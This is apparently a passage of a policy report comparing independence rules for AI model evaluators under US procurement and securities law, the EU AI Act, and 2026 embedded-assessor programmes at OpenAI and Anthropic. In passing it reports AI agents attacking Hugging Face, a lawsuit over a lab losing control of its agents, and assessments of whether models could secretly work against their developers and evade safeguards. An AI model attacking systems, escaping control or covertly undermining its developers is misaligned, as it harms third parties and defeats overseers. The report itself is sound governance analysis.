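Suppose the agency instead pays B to draft criteria for buying a chatbot. A limitation on future contracting would bar B and its affiliates from competing for the sale, but it would not bar Lab A. If Lab A then won a $100 million contract and made a $20 million profit, B's share of the profit would be $3 million. If Lab A spent $30 million of the contract on B's computers, B would receive ten times its profit share in fees.

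The proposal covers B's hosting better than its shares in Lab A. One of its examples of biased ground rules is a contractor that drafts evaluation criteria and may later be a subcontractor on the resulting purchase. If B hosted the chatbot, it would be a subcontractor, so the limitation could bar it from hosting even though it does not control Lab A. But Lab A could still run the chatbot on another company's computers, and B would still gain through its shares. To prevent that, the officer would have to hire someone else to draft the criteria.

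### The stricter rule for company auditors

US securities law treats ownership much more strictly. Rule 2-01 of the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC's) Regulation S-X requires the accountants who audit listed companies to be independent. An accountant fails the general test if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that the accountant could not judge the client impartially. The rule also sets more specific bans, several of which apply without proof of control.

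An accounting firm loses its independence if it has any direct investment in a client, or if the client has bought or agreed to buy any direct investment in the firm. This applies whether or not the investment carries voting rights. Under a similar rule for AI testers, Cloud Firm B could not test Lab A's model if it owned even 0.1 percent of Lab A. Scale would have lost its independence from Meta in May 2024, when Meta first invested in it, nine months before the AI Safety Institute selected Scale.

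The SEC's rules also generally cover any company that has significant influence over the client, provided that the client is material to that company. Accounting standards presume such influence when a company holds at least 20 percent of the voting shares, and they treat board seats, exchanges of managers and dependence on technology as other signs of it. A tester partly owned by Microsoft might therefore not count as independent of OpenAI under such rules.

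The SEC also forbids most business relationships between auditors and their clients, except for professional services and ordinary purchases. Under this rule, Tester C could rent computers from a lab's cloud business at the normal price, but Tester B could not sell hosting to a lab it tested. The SEC also bars auditors from designing a client's financial systems, because they would be checking their own work. Scale had a similar problem when it evaluated models trained on its data.

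But the SEC lets companies pay their own auditors, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. Copying the SEC's rules would therefore let C earn most of its income from labs.

Strict ownership rules can work in a concentrated market, as they do for the four accounting firms that audit most of the largest US companies. The comparison with AI testing is imperfect, because the law guarantees demand for independent accountants by requiring listed companies to have audits, while much AI testing is voluntary. Accountants can also learn their trade without owning part of a client or building its products, whereas many of the best AI testers learned theirs at the labs.

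### Would anyone be left to test the models?

An agency that disqualified every company with any relationship to a lab might have no bidders. Nearly all testers use the labs' models and rent computers from cloud providers. Many sell their services to labs, and even a small company's pension fund may own shares in Microsoft and Google.

The objection is a good reason to ignore trivial ties, but not a 49 percent shareholder. An agency could also exclude a company from particular tests instead of the whole programme. B might teach officials useful things about computer security even if it never scored a model.

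Fixed thresholds would make decisions more consistent. An agency could bar a tester from judging a lab, or the lab's direct competitors, if the tester owned any of the lab's shares outside a diversified fund. It could apply the same bar if the lab or one of its major investors owned at least 5 percent of the tester. Smaller stakes would require disclosure and a written explanation. These rules would exclude B, and Scale after 2025, from the conflicted tests. A small holding, such as Anthropic's investment in Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, might require only the disclosure and explanation.

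Ordinary purchases at public prices would not count, but large discounts or free computing would. Any ownership threshold would also need an exception for unusual rights, since an investor with 4 percent and a veto may have more influence than one with 10 percent and no votes.

Revenue is harder to limit. The international ethics code for accountants requires extra safeguards when a listed client provides more than 15 percent of a firm's fees for two years in a row. If Tester C earned its 60 percent equally from five labs, each would provide 12 percent, so C would stay under that threshold while still depending on the industry. A limit of 50 percent on revenue from all labs together would exclude C, but could also exclude many of the companies that know how to test a frontier model. Until more government work is available, an agency might do better to require C to disclose all its income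 from each lab, and to repeat some of C's tests.

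## 2024 to 2026: the European Union's independence rules for product assessors

A US contracting officer has to weigh a tester's ties to the labs for each new contract, but the European Union settles much of this question in advance for many regulated products. Only approved organizations may assess these products, and a company that makes or sells them cannot get approval. The EU's 2024 AI Act applies this system to some AI products but not to frontier models.

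### How a notified body works

A notified body is an independent organization that an EU member state has designated to check products against EU law. Many are commercial inspection companies. The German TÜV companies, for example, grew out of an association that more than 20 entrepreneurs founded after a brewery boiler exploded in 1865, according to Koivula and Tlaie's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (2025).

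An organization applies to the notifying authority in its own country. The authority checks its independence and skills, then notifies the European Commission (the EU's executive) and the other member states, which can object. The authority monitors the organization afterwards. The Commission must also investigate, where necessary, if there is reason to doubt an organization's competence or independence, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, *Article 37 Challenge to the Competence of Notified Bodies*.

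The company that makes the product normally pays for the assessment. Under the AI Act, it can usually choose any notified body designated for that kind of system, according to the text on Springlex, a legal website. The body examines the technical documentation and the company's procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products. If these comply with the law, it issues a certificate. The company can then put the CE mark on the product and sell it throughout the EU, but remains legally responsible for it. AI Act certificates last up to four or five years, depending on the type of system, and the body can suspend or withdraw one if the system stops complying.

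A notified body therefore has more power than Tester C would have in the hypothetical case, because it can keep a product off the market, whereas C would give an agency a report. But the companies that a notified body assesses also pay its fees.

### What Articles 31 and 33 require

Article 31 of the AI Act sets the conditions for notified bodies. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 31* page, requires a notified body to be independent of the provider, the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name. It must also be independent of the provider's competitors and of "any other operator having an economic interest" in the system. Operators include importers, distributors and organizations that use the system in their work.

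Unlike the US definition of an affiliate, this requirement does not depend on control. It also sets no limit on shareholdings, so a national authority would have to decide whether owning 1 percent of a provider was too much.

The body, its top managers and its assessors may not take a direct part in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems. "High-risk" is the Act's category for systems that could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights, such as software that screens job applicants. The ban covers all such systems, not only the one being assessed, but a body may use assessed systems that it needs for its own operations.

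A body must also avoid any other work that might compromise its judgement, and Article 31 specifically mentions consultancy. It could not charge Lab A for advice on passing an assessment and then carry out the assessment.

Article 31 of the AI Act has no explicit rule on staff pay. The EU's 2008 template for product laws forbids making managers' and assessors' pay depend on the results of assessments, and the EU's medical device regulation has a similar ban. The AI Act does require procedures to safeguard impartiality. A bonus for each approved system would probably violate that requirement, but a bonus for keeping a large client would be harder to challenge.

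Staff may share what they learn only with the authorities that supervise the body, unless the law requires disclosure. This gives a provider some protection that Lab A's rivals would have to negotiate for under subpart 9.5. The body must also have enough technical, legal and scientific staff with experience of the relevant kinds of AI, including people who can evaluate work that outsiders do for it. It needs liability insurance unless its member state takes on the liability or does the assessment itself.

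Article 33, which has applied since August 2025, covers notified bodies' subcontractors and subsidiaries, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 33*. A notified body must ensure that they also meet Article 31, and it takes full responsibility for their work, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 33 Subsidiaries of Notified Bodies and Subcontracting*. It must publish a list of its subsidiaries and, according to activeMind.legal, keep records of each subcontractor's qualifications and work for five years after the subcontract ends. A similar rule in the United States would have required MITRE to look into McKinsey's clients before giving the firm part of its work for the FDA.

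The body also needs the provider's agreement before it subcontracts any work. This rule helps protect the provider's secrets, but Lab A could use it to reject a subcontractor known for demanding tests.

### The three candidates under Article 31

Article 31 covers notified bodies, which assess high-risk systems. It would not apply to the hypothetical contract, because the agency wants a test of three developers' models. But suppose the EU set the same conditions for anyone who tested models.

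| Candidate | Under Article 31's conditions | Under US rules |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A | Excluded from all three tests, as the provider of one model and a competitor of the other two providers | Could offer to subcontract the conflicted tests, or the agency could grant a waiver |
| Cloud Firm B | Probably excluded, because it sells access to Lab A's model and profits from it | The officer decides whether the 15 percent stake and the hosting fees matter, and B can offer a mitigation plan |
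| Tester C | Eligible if the labs pay it only for assessments, but probably not if it also advises them on their products | The officer decides whether earning 60 percent of its revenue from labs is too much |

A firewall or an independent subcontractor would not help Lab A, because the notified body itself has to be independent. Article 31 also has no equivalent of the US waiver. In exceptional cases, such as a threat to public security or people's lives, a national authority can let a provider sell a high-risk system for a limited time before the assessment is complete. This is more transparent than waiving a conflict, because a missing assessment is hard to mistake for an independent one.

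Article 31 is surprisingly lenient towards C. Notified bodies normally depend on fees from the industry they assess, so a body that earned all its income from five labs could qualify. Under the proposed US rule of January 2025, an officer could treat the same dependence as a serious conflict.

### Why a frontier model does not get a certificate

Notified bodies assess some AI systems, but they do not certify frontier models. The AI Act distinguishes an AI system, such as a program that identifies faces, from a general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which developers can build into many different systems.

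Most providers of high-risk systems, including systems for hiring or education, check their own compliance. The Act requires a notified body mainly for biometric systems that do not fully follow official standards, and for AI in products that already need an outside assessment, such as many medical devices. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system, a public authority acts as the notified body, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. In March 2026 the inspection company DEKRA announced that it was the first organization authorized to assess biometric systems under the Act, as Biometric Update's *DEKRA to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems* reported.

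The Act's 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, may add to the confusion. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) includes generative AI systems, including those based on general-purpose models, in its list of technologies for which a body can seek designation. A body with that designation could assess a medical device that contained Lab A's model, but it would certify only the device, not the model.

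The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules, because the technical standards and the national arrangements for assessment were late.

| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Notified bodies | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties of general-purpose model developers | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
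| High-risk uses that the Act lists, such as biometrics and hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products under EU safety laws | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Notified bodies that already assess those products under other EU laws can assess the AI in them for now, if an authority has checked their independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

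### How the Commission can evaluate a model

The Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models. Developers of models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models, must evaluate them and reduce serious dangers, but do not need approval before release.

Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office run its own evaluation if a developer's information is not enough to assess its compliance with the law, or to investigate systemic risks. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Commission may appoint independent experts to do the work, demand access to the model, and fine a developer that refuses. Under the detailed rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can ask for the model's weights and for as much access as the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging,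 which would help keep the test questions secret. CAISI has to obtain such things by agreement.

When the Commission appoints an expert, it must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources that the expert shares with a provider. It must also consider the expert's contracts with the developer or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. A developer can object, but the objection can end the appointment only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria.

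C would do worse here than under Article 31 because all its recent contracts with labs would count, including those with labs whose models it was not evaluating. The contracts would not automatically disqualify C, but the Commission could hardly overlook them when they supply 60 percent of its revenue.

The Commission can also choose experts from the Act's scientific panel, up to 60 specialists who advise the AI Office and can alert it to dangerous models. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars members from working for an AI provider or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. Members must declare any other interest that someone might reasonably think compromises them, including relevant interests of close family, and the panel's secretariat publishes the declarations.

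If C's biologist joined the panel, she would have to declare her shares in Lab A. The regulation does not forbid members from owning shares, so the Commission would have to decide whether she could evaluate Lab A's model. The public would at least know about her shares, whereas subpart 3.11 would not require her to tell even her employer about them before the virus test for CAISI.

The Commission has only begun to use these powers. On 29 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, some of them about independent external evaluations, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In October the Commission confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic and OpenAI over incidents involving their AI agents. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying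 that the rules would not apply to a model during testing unless it escaped and affected the EU market. On that reading, the Commission may have to wait until a model is released, while CAISI can test it earlier if the lab agrees.

In November 2026 the AI Office also chose an outside consortium to develop tests of models' hacking abilities and carry out assessments on demand, according to ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*. The members are two consulting firms, Capgemini and Wavestone, and LNE, France's national testing laboratory. Consulting firms often work for technology companies, so the Commission should ask these two which AI labs they have as clients, as the FDA should have asked McKinsey about its own.

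### External evaluators under the Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show they are meeting their duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models, in addition to running their own tests.

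A developer does not need an outside evaluator in two cases. The first is when the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The second is when the developer searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and found nobody suitable. It must then account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

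The second exception resembles the scarcity argument for a US waiver, but the lab, rather than a senior official, makes the initial decision. The lab has to justify that decision in its report to the AI Office, which can then question it.

The Code's criteria for a qualified evaluator cover expertise, information security and confidentiality. They do not limit how much of the evaluator's revenue may come from labs, and the lab chooses the evaluator. C could probably qualify easily. The AI Office has held a workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, so it may add requirements later.

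### What happened with breast implants and other medical devices

Europe has relied on notified bodies for medical devices since the 1990s, with mixed results. The best-known failure involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that made silicone breast implants. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified PIP's quality system and regularly visited the factory, but announced the visits in advance. PIP hid that it was filling many implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received PIP implants. A French court sentenced the company's founder to four years in prison in 2013.

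TÜV Rheinland said that PIP had deceived it too, and the case does not show that the company was lenient in order to keep a client. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine the manufacturer's business records, although they had to act on evidence of a problem. In 2021 a Paris appeal court nevertheless found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

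An AI lab could mislead an assessor in a similar way by providing a safer version of its model than the one it sells. An assessor with no ties to the lab would still miss this if it only read documents and tested the version it was given.

A 2012 investigation provided more direct evidence that competition for clients can weaken assessments. Journalists from the BMJ, a medical journal, and the *Daily Telegraph* posed as the makers of an artificial hip with known design problems, and some notified bodies appeared willing to approve it. Manufacturers could choose among dozens of bodies, so a strict body risked losing business to more lenient ones.

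The EU responded with a tougher regulation in 2017. It required unannounced audits and closer scrutiny of the notified bodies, but contributed to a shortage of assessors. Only about 20 bodies had qualified when the regulation took effect in May 2021, compared with more than 50 under the old rules. By October 2022 manufacturers had filed about 8,000 applications under the new regulation, and the bodies had issued about 2,000 certificates. The EU extended the deadlines for older devices in 2023, in some cases to the end of 2028.

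### What would have to change for frontier models

To use notified bodies for frontier models, the EU would first have to amend the AI Act to require a certificate before a model's release. It would also need criteria for passing, which are harder to set for a model than for the gel in an implant. A four-year certificate would make little sense for models that change every few months, so a lab would need a new assessment after each major update.

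The lab should not choose its own assessor. The Omnibus already prevents this in one narrow case. If Lab A builds a biometric system on its own model and the system needs an outside assessment, the Commission entrusts the work to a notified body, though Lab A still pays that body directly. A body that wanted more of this work would have to satisfy the Commission.

Koivula and Tlaie go further and propose a common fund that would select and pay assessors. Each leading AI company might contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which Koivula and Tlaie put at roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund, and assessors would rotate between companies after a set period. The fund would make C less dependent on any one lab, but C's income would still come from the industry. The EU should probably make the payments compulsory, since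 labs that disliked strict reports could otherwise stop contributing.

Surprise checks would be easier for AI models than for implants. An assessor could buy access to Lab A's model as an ordinary customer and compare its answers with those of the version it had certified. The assessor could demand an explanation for any differences, though these would not prove fraud, because labs adjust their models for many reasons.

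Finding enough assessors would be harder. Article 31 would exclude the labs and probably their cloud providers, and existing notified bodies know more about medical devices and machinery than about frontier models. These bodies could hire people from the labs, but would then have to deal with any shares those people held in the labs. The EU could start with the Commission's own evaluations and require certificates only once enough independent bodies had qualified. If it required certificates sooner, it would have to hold up new models or postpone the rules, as it postponed those for medical devices in 2023 and for high-risk AI in 2026.

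## Autumn 2026: independent assessors chosen by the AI companies

In the United States, AI labs choose their own outside assessors, whereas the EU's amended AI Act has the Commission choose the assessor in one narrow case so that the lab cannot. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI brought outside evaluators into their offices to examine unreleased models and safety practices, and President Trump unveiled a voluntary accord that calls for such evaluators. No contracting officer checks these evaluators for conflicts of interest, because their agreements are with the labs, not the government. Their independence depends on the terms they can negotiate and on standards that evaluators have mostly written themselves.

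### Pledges, then a voluntary accord

In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and pledged to let outside evaluators into his company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded by promising evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

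Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, which already had a deal to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses. Accenture could therefore lose business if it reported damaging findings about Anthropic. NPR found nothing about this potential conflict in either company's press release.

On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) signed the White House accord. They promised, among other things, to have "an independent external auditor or evaluator" assess their safety practices. That phrase does not specify who chooses the auditor, who pays or what counts as independent.

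The White House seemed content to let the companies decide. An official said the companies had the most expertise and needed to agree on what they wanted (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*). Some officials also considered the existing evaluators too close to the labs. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese labs review each other's models, which would give reviewers access to their rivals' secrets and an incentive to judge them harshly.

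In October Anthropic began giving employee-like access to METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates frontier models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team works in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic can require some redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that an independent evaluator should not own equity in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture could pass this test despite its sales deal, because a firm of its size hardly depends on one AI company.

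### OpenAI's first four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It presented the programme as part of its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. California had sued OpenAI the same week over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control of the company's agents, so OpenAI had good reason to want outsiders' approval.

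| Assessor | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six staff for four months; OpenAI selects the employees they may interview |
| METR | Model behaviour and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A narrower scope than METR had proposed in October |
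| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception | Six weeks from early December; OpenAI decides on requests for more access |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience, but Goodfire will also publish findings |

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, gives the most detailed account of its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It accepts no payment, although OpenAI provides computing power and a workspace. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee on the project. Transluce controls its report's conclusions, but OpenAI can ask it to remove non-public information. Under the agreement, Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. Transluce will publish a record of the access it requested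 and what OpenAI refused.

Apollo's interviews have their own restrictions. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who suspected managers of hiding a problem therefore could not discuss it with Apollo in confidence. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain such limits publicly an essential part of the pilot.

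Few people think this amounts to an employee's access, and Transluce itself says it does not. Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

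Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over much of what the assessors examine. The magazine discloses its own conflict of interest, which is that its parent organization has sued OpenAI, but the published terms support its description of the arrangement. thezvi is less critical, praising the choice of assessors and accepting that the programme may satisfy the accord, though not Altman's promise.

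### If a federal agency relies on the report

Suppose Lab A chooses an assessor, and the Commerce Department reads the assessor's public report on Lab A and decides not to restrict Lab A's model. The department bought nothing from the assessor, so subpart 9.5 does not require anyone to ask what else the assessor does for Lab A. Officials who could not check the assessor's work would be accepting its conclusions without scrutiny.

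The answer changes if the department pays the same assessor to extend the work or explain what it means for export controls. That would be a service contract, so an officer would have to consider the assessor's ties to Lab A before awarding it. The assessor would also be reviewing its own earlier conclusions and might be reluctant to admit a mistake.

An agency might instead require every company that wants to sell it a model to submit an outside assessment. Each company would then hire its own assessor, and the agency would still have no contract with the assessors. If the agency made the assessment a formal qualification requirement, it could approve particular testing services and make independence a condition of approval. In an ordinary purchase, it could ask bidders to disclose the assessor's fees, owners and other clients, and what the company had removed from the report. The agency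 should also ask for the removed material, since a company that submits a report to win a contract has little reason to object to showing the buyer all of it, at least in confidence.

### AEF-1 and the September letter

Evaluators have tried to agree on terms of their own. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of testing organizations, published the standard AEF-1 in December 2025. The Forum has an interest in the subject because the standard describes the Forum's own members. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance*.

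An evaluator that adopts AEF-1 answers a checklist about its working conditions and conflicts of interest. The lab whose system is being evaluated must not have organizational or financial control over the evaluator. If a competitor of that lab owns part of the evaluator, the evaluator must disclose this. The evaluator also states whether any staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work for" the lab or a direct competitor. Under a general provision, it should clearly disclose relevant potential conflicts.

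Disclosing a conflict of interest has less effect here than in federal purchasing, where a contracting officer who learns of a significant conflict has to address it. A reader of an AEF-1 checklist can only decide how much to trust the report.

The checklist can still be useful. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed to spend five business days evaluating OpenAI's Astra model before its release. According to NPR, it disclosed that under AEF-1, at least 20 days are often necessary, and that SecureBio had actually received four. Without the checklist, readers might have mistaken the result for that of a full evaluation.

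In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum published stricter conditions in an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Under these conditions, frontier labs should not own or govern an embedded evaluator or have other significant business with it, and its payment should not depend on its findings. Labs should give evaluators the same access as highly privileged employees and let them speak directly to the board. Labs could remove information from a report only temporarily and to protect certain interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and security. The letter also calls for protection against retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report.

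Accenture's sales deal would probably break the condition on other business. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI also falls short, even though Transluce's chief executive signed the letter in a personal capacity. Transluce gets much narrower access than a senior employee, and a complete ban on publishing results about internal models goes further than temporary redactions. Transluce presumably thought that limited access was better than none, and it may be right. But Transluce chairs the Forum, and if it could not get the Forum's terms, smaller evaluators will struggle to. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

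### Job talks during an assessment

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 is full of loopholes. People involved in the Forum had pointed him to the standard after he criticized the group's ties to the AI industry in an earlier post. The Forum does not appear to have replied publicly to the second post.

First, he objects that the employment question covers only the present. An evaluator who left the lab a month ago, or who has a job offer from it, could truthfully answer "No". By contrast, *PNAS*, a scientific journal, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

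Bak-Coleman's main example is METR's study of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, published two weeks before Anthropic listed its shares. One of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the checklist recorded no simultaneous employment, which was literally correct. METR did not hide the talks, since Bak-Coleman's source is METR's own disclosures. AEF-1's general provision on conflicts would arguably have required METR to mention them even though the checklist did not ask. The fault is mainly in the checklist, which should ask directly about recent work and job negotiations. Even subpart 3.11, which would not cover a safety test, counts negotiating for a job as a possible conflict.

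Even with disclosure, there was a fairly strong case for reassigning this person, because outsiders could not check the work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on hidden evidence, but readers had to trust its interpretation. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the full evidence was commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about.

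That is a reasonable argument for redaction. Redaction also makes strict conflict rules more important, because a reader who cannot see the evidence has little to rely on except the evaluator's independence.

Bak-Coleman gives two more examples. A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Another left OpenAI for METR and worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI, but the report's checklist did not mention his former job. Neither case shows that the researcher was biased, but a question about the past few years would have brought both to readers' attention. OpenAI's new programme has provisions on conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, which may cover some such cases.

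### Goodfire and its investor

Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 forbids the lab under evaluation from controlling the assessor but doesn't forbid the lab's competitors from doing so. Anthropic could control a company that assesses OpenAI without breaking that rule, as long as the company disclosed Anthropic's shareholding.

Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire. Anthropic invested in the company in April 2025, and OpenAI chose it as an assessor the following year. If Anthropic still owns the shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them but would let the work go ahead. He adds that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The example illustrates the gap in the rule but is weak evidence that anyone has exploited it.

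Anthropic, an investor in Goodfire, could gain from a harsh report on OpenAI. The more practical worry is probably that OpenAI's information could reach Anthropic, because Goodfire's researchers will study OpenAI's training runs from the inside. OpenAI can protect itself with confidentiality terms, and Anthropic's investment was public when OpenAI picked Goodfire. The public has no similar protection against a slanted report.

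Goodfire's role raises another problem, unrelated to Anthropic. Its researchers are supposed to help OpenAI debug models and improve their behaviour. If they later assess those models, they will partly be judging their own work. European notified bodies may not advise the companies they certify for this reason. It would be clearer to call Goodfire's work technical help and leave the assessment to the other three.

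A rule used by American heart specialists would close the gap without excluding anyone's expertise. Under that rule, an expert with ties to a competitor can discuss a treatment but cannot vote on recommendations those ties affect. Similarly, Goodfire could explain what it found inside a model, and an assessor without such an investor could decide how serious it was.

### Families, donors and the next invitation

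Bak-Coleman also criticizes AEF-1 for being too lenient about family, friends and colleagues. This is a difficult problem in a field of a few dozen organizations. Curi reported that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR says he joined after the investigation had finished. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have close relationships with employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Disclosure is probably enough for a shared building, but a spouse on the board of the company under investigation would be a good reason to give the job to someone else.

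His complaint about money is that donors to an evaluator can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. This matters most for evaluators that refuse to charge the labs, because they have to find money elsewhere. METR, for example, does not accept compensation for its risk assessments, but it receives free access to models and has acknowledged that this gives it a reason to stay on cordial terms with the companies. A donor with a large holding in one lab may not try to influence any report, but readers should know about the holding. A simple fix would be for evaluators to ask major donors to declare their AI investments.

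AEF-1 also cannot prevent an evaluator from softening a report to be invited back. METR's record suggests that this pressure has not determined its conclusions so far. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). METR agreed with the claim but called the evidence inadequate. It criticized a staff survey for its small sample and vague questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. Anthropic still gave METR deeper access that autumn.

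In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. These are substantive criticisms, published subject to Anthropic's redaction rights, but METR agreed with Anthropic on the main conclusion both times. A harder test of this arrangement will come when an evaluator decides that a profitable model is too dangerous to release.

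### A clearinghouse between the labs and the assessors

Most of these problems start because the lab chooses its assessor. The day before the accord, the Federation of American Scientists, the think tank that had proposed a National AI Laboratory, published *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). The plan would create a federal clearinghouse with the power to accredit AI auditors against minimum standards. Participating labs would pay fees into the system, and the clearinghouse would assign an auditor to each audit. A lab would still pay for its own assessment, but it could not reward a lenient auditor with more work.

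The clearinghouse resembles the fund that Koivula and Tlaie proposed for Europe, except that the government would oversee the clearinghouse directly. Their fund would get its first money from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

The clearinghouse has two weaknesses. First, joining would be voluntary, so the labs with the most to hide might stay out unless customers or the law pushed them to join. Second, a federal clearinghouse would be exposed to partisan influence. The federation itself argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more of this influence, and offers that as a reason to use private auditors. Officials who wanted a lenient report could still assign a lenient auditor. Random assignment among qualified auditors would reduce that risk, if there were enough of them to choose from.

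Subpart 9.5 might not apply to the auditors either, because the government would assign them and not necessarily buy their services. Congress would need to put the conflict rules into the accreditation standards, including rules on past employment and competitors' shares, which AEF-1 leaves out.

### Tester C inside Lab A

Suppose Lab A invites Tester C to be one of its embedded assessors. The various standards disagree about whether C is independent.

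| Standard | C, which earns 60 percent of its revenue from labs | C's biologist, who owns shares in Lab A |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's test | Could fail if much of that revenue comes from Lab A | Excluded, if the ban on equity covers individual staff |
| AEF-1 | Passes unless Lab A's payments amount to financial control | C should disclose her shares as a relevant conflict |
| The Forum's letter | Passes if the labs pay it only for evaluations, whatever the results | C must disclose and mitigate the conflict |
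| The clearinghouse | Could qualify, but Lab A could not choose it | Depends on the accreditation rules |

Anthropic's test would be harder on a small company like C than on Accenture, and the Forum's letter would do the reverse. The letter seems to address the real danger better in Accenture's case, while Anthropic's test seems to address it better in C's. A good standard would include both and apply the ban on equity to everyone who designs the tests or interprets the results.

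Even if C passes, its agreement with Lab A could mislead an agency. Suppose C works under terms like Transluce's and tests two models on ten tasks related to making a virus. The model on sale completes one task, and a stronger model that Lab A uses only internally completes four. C gives both results to Lab A's board but can publish only the first. An official at CAISI who reads the public report might conclude that Lab A's models pose little danger, even though C has reported nothing false.

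CAISI could hire C to repeat the work, and C would then have to satisfy a contracting officer. But C's promise to Lab A might still prevent it from sharing what it already knew. CAISI would do better to use its own testing agreement with Lab A to ask for the full version of any outside assessment and for permission to question the assessors in private.
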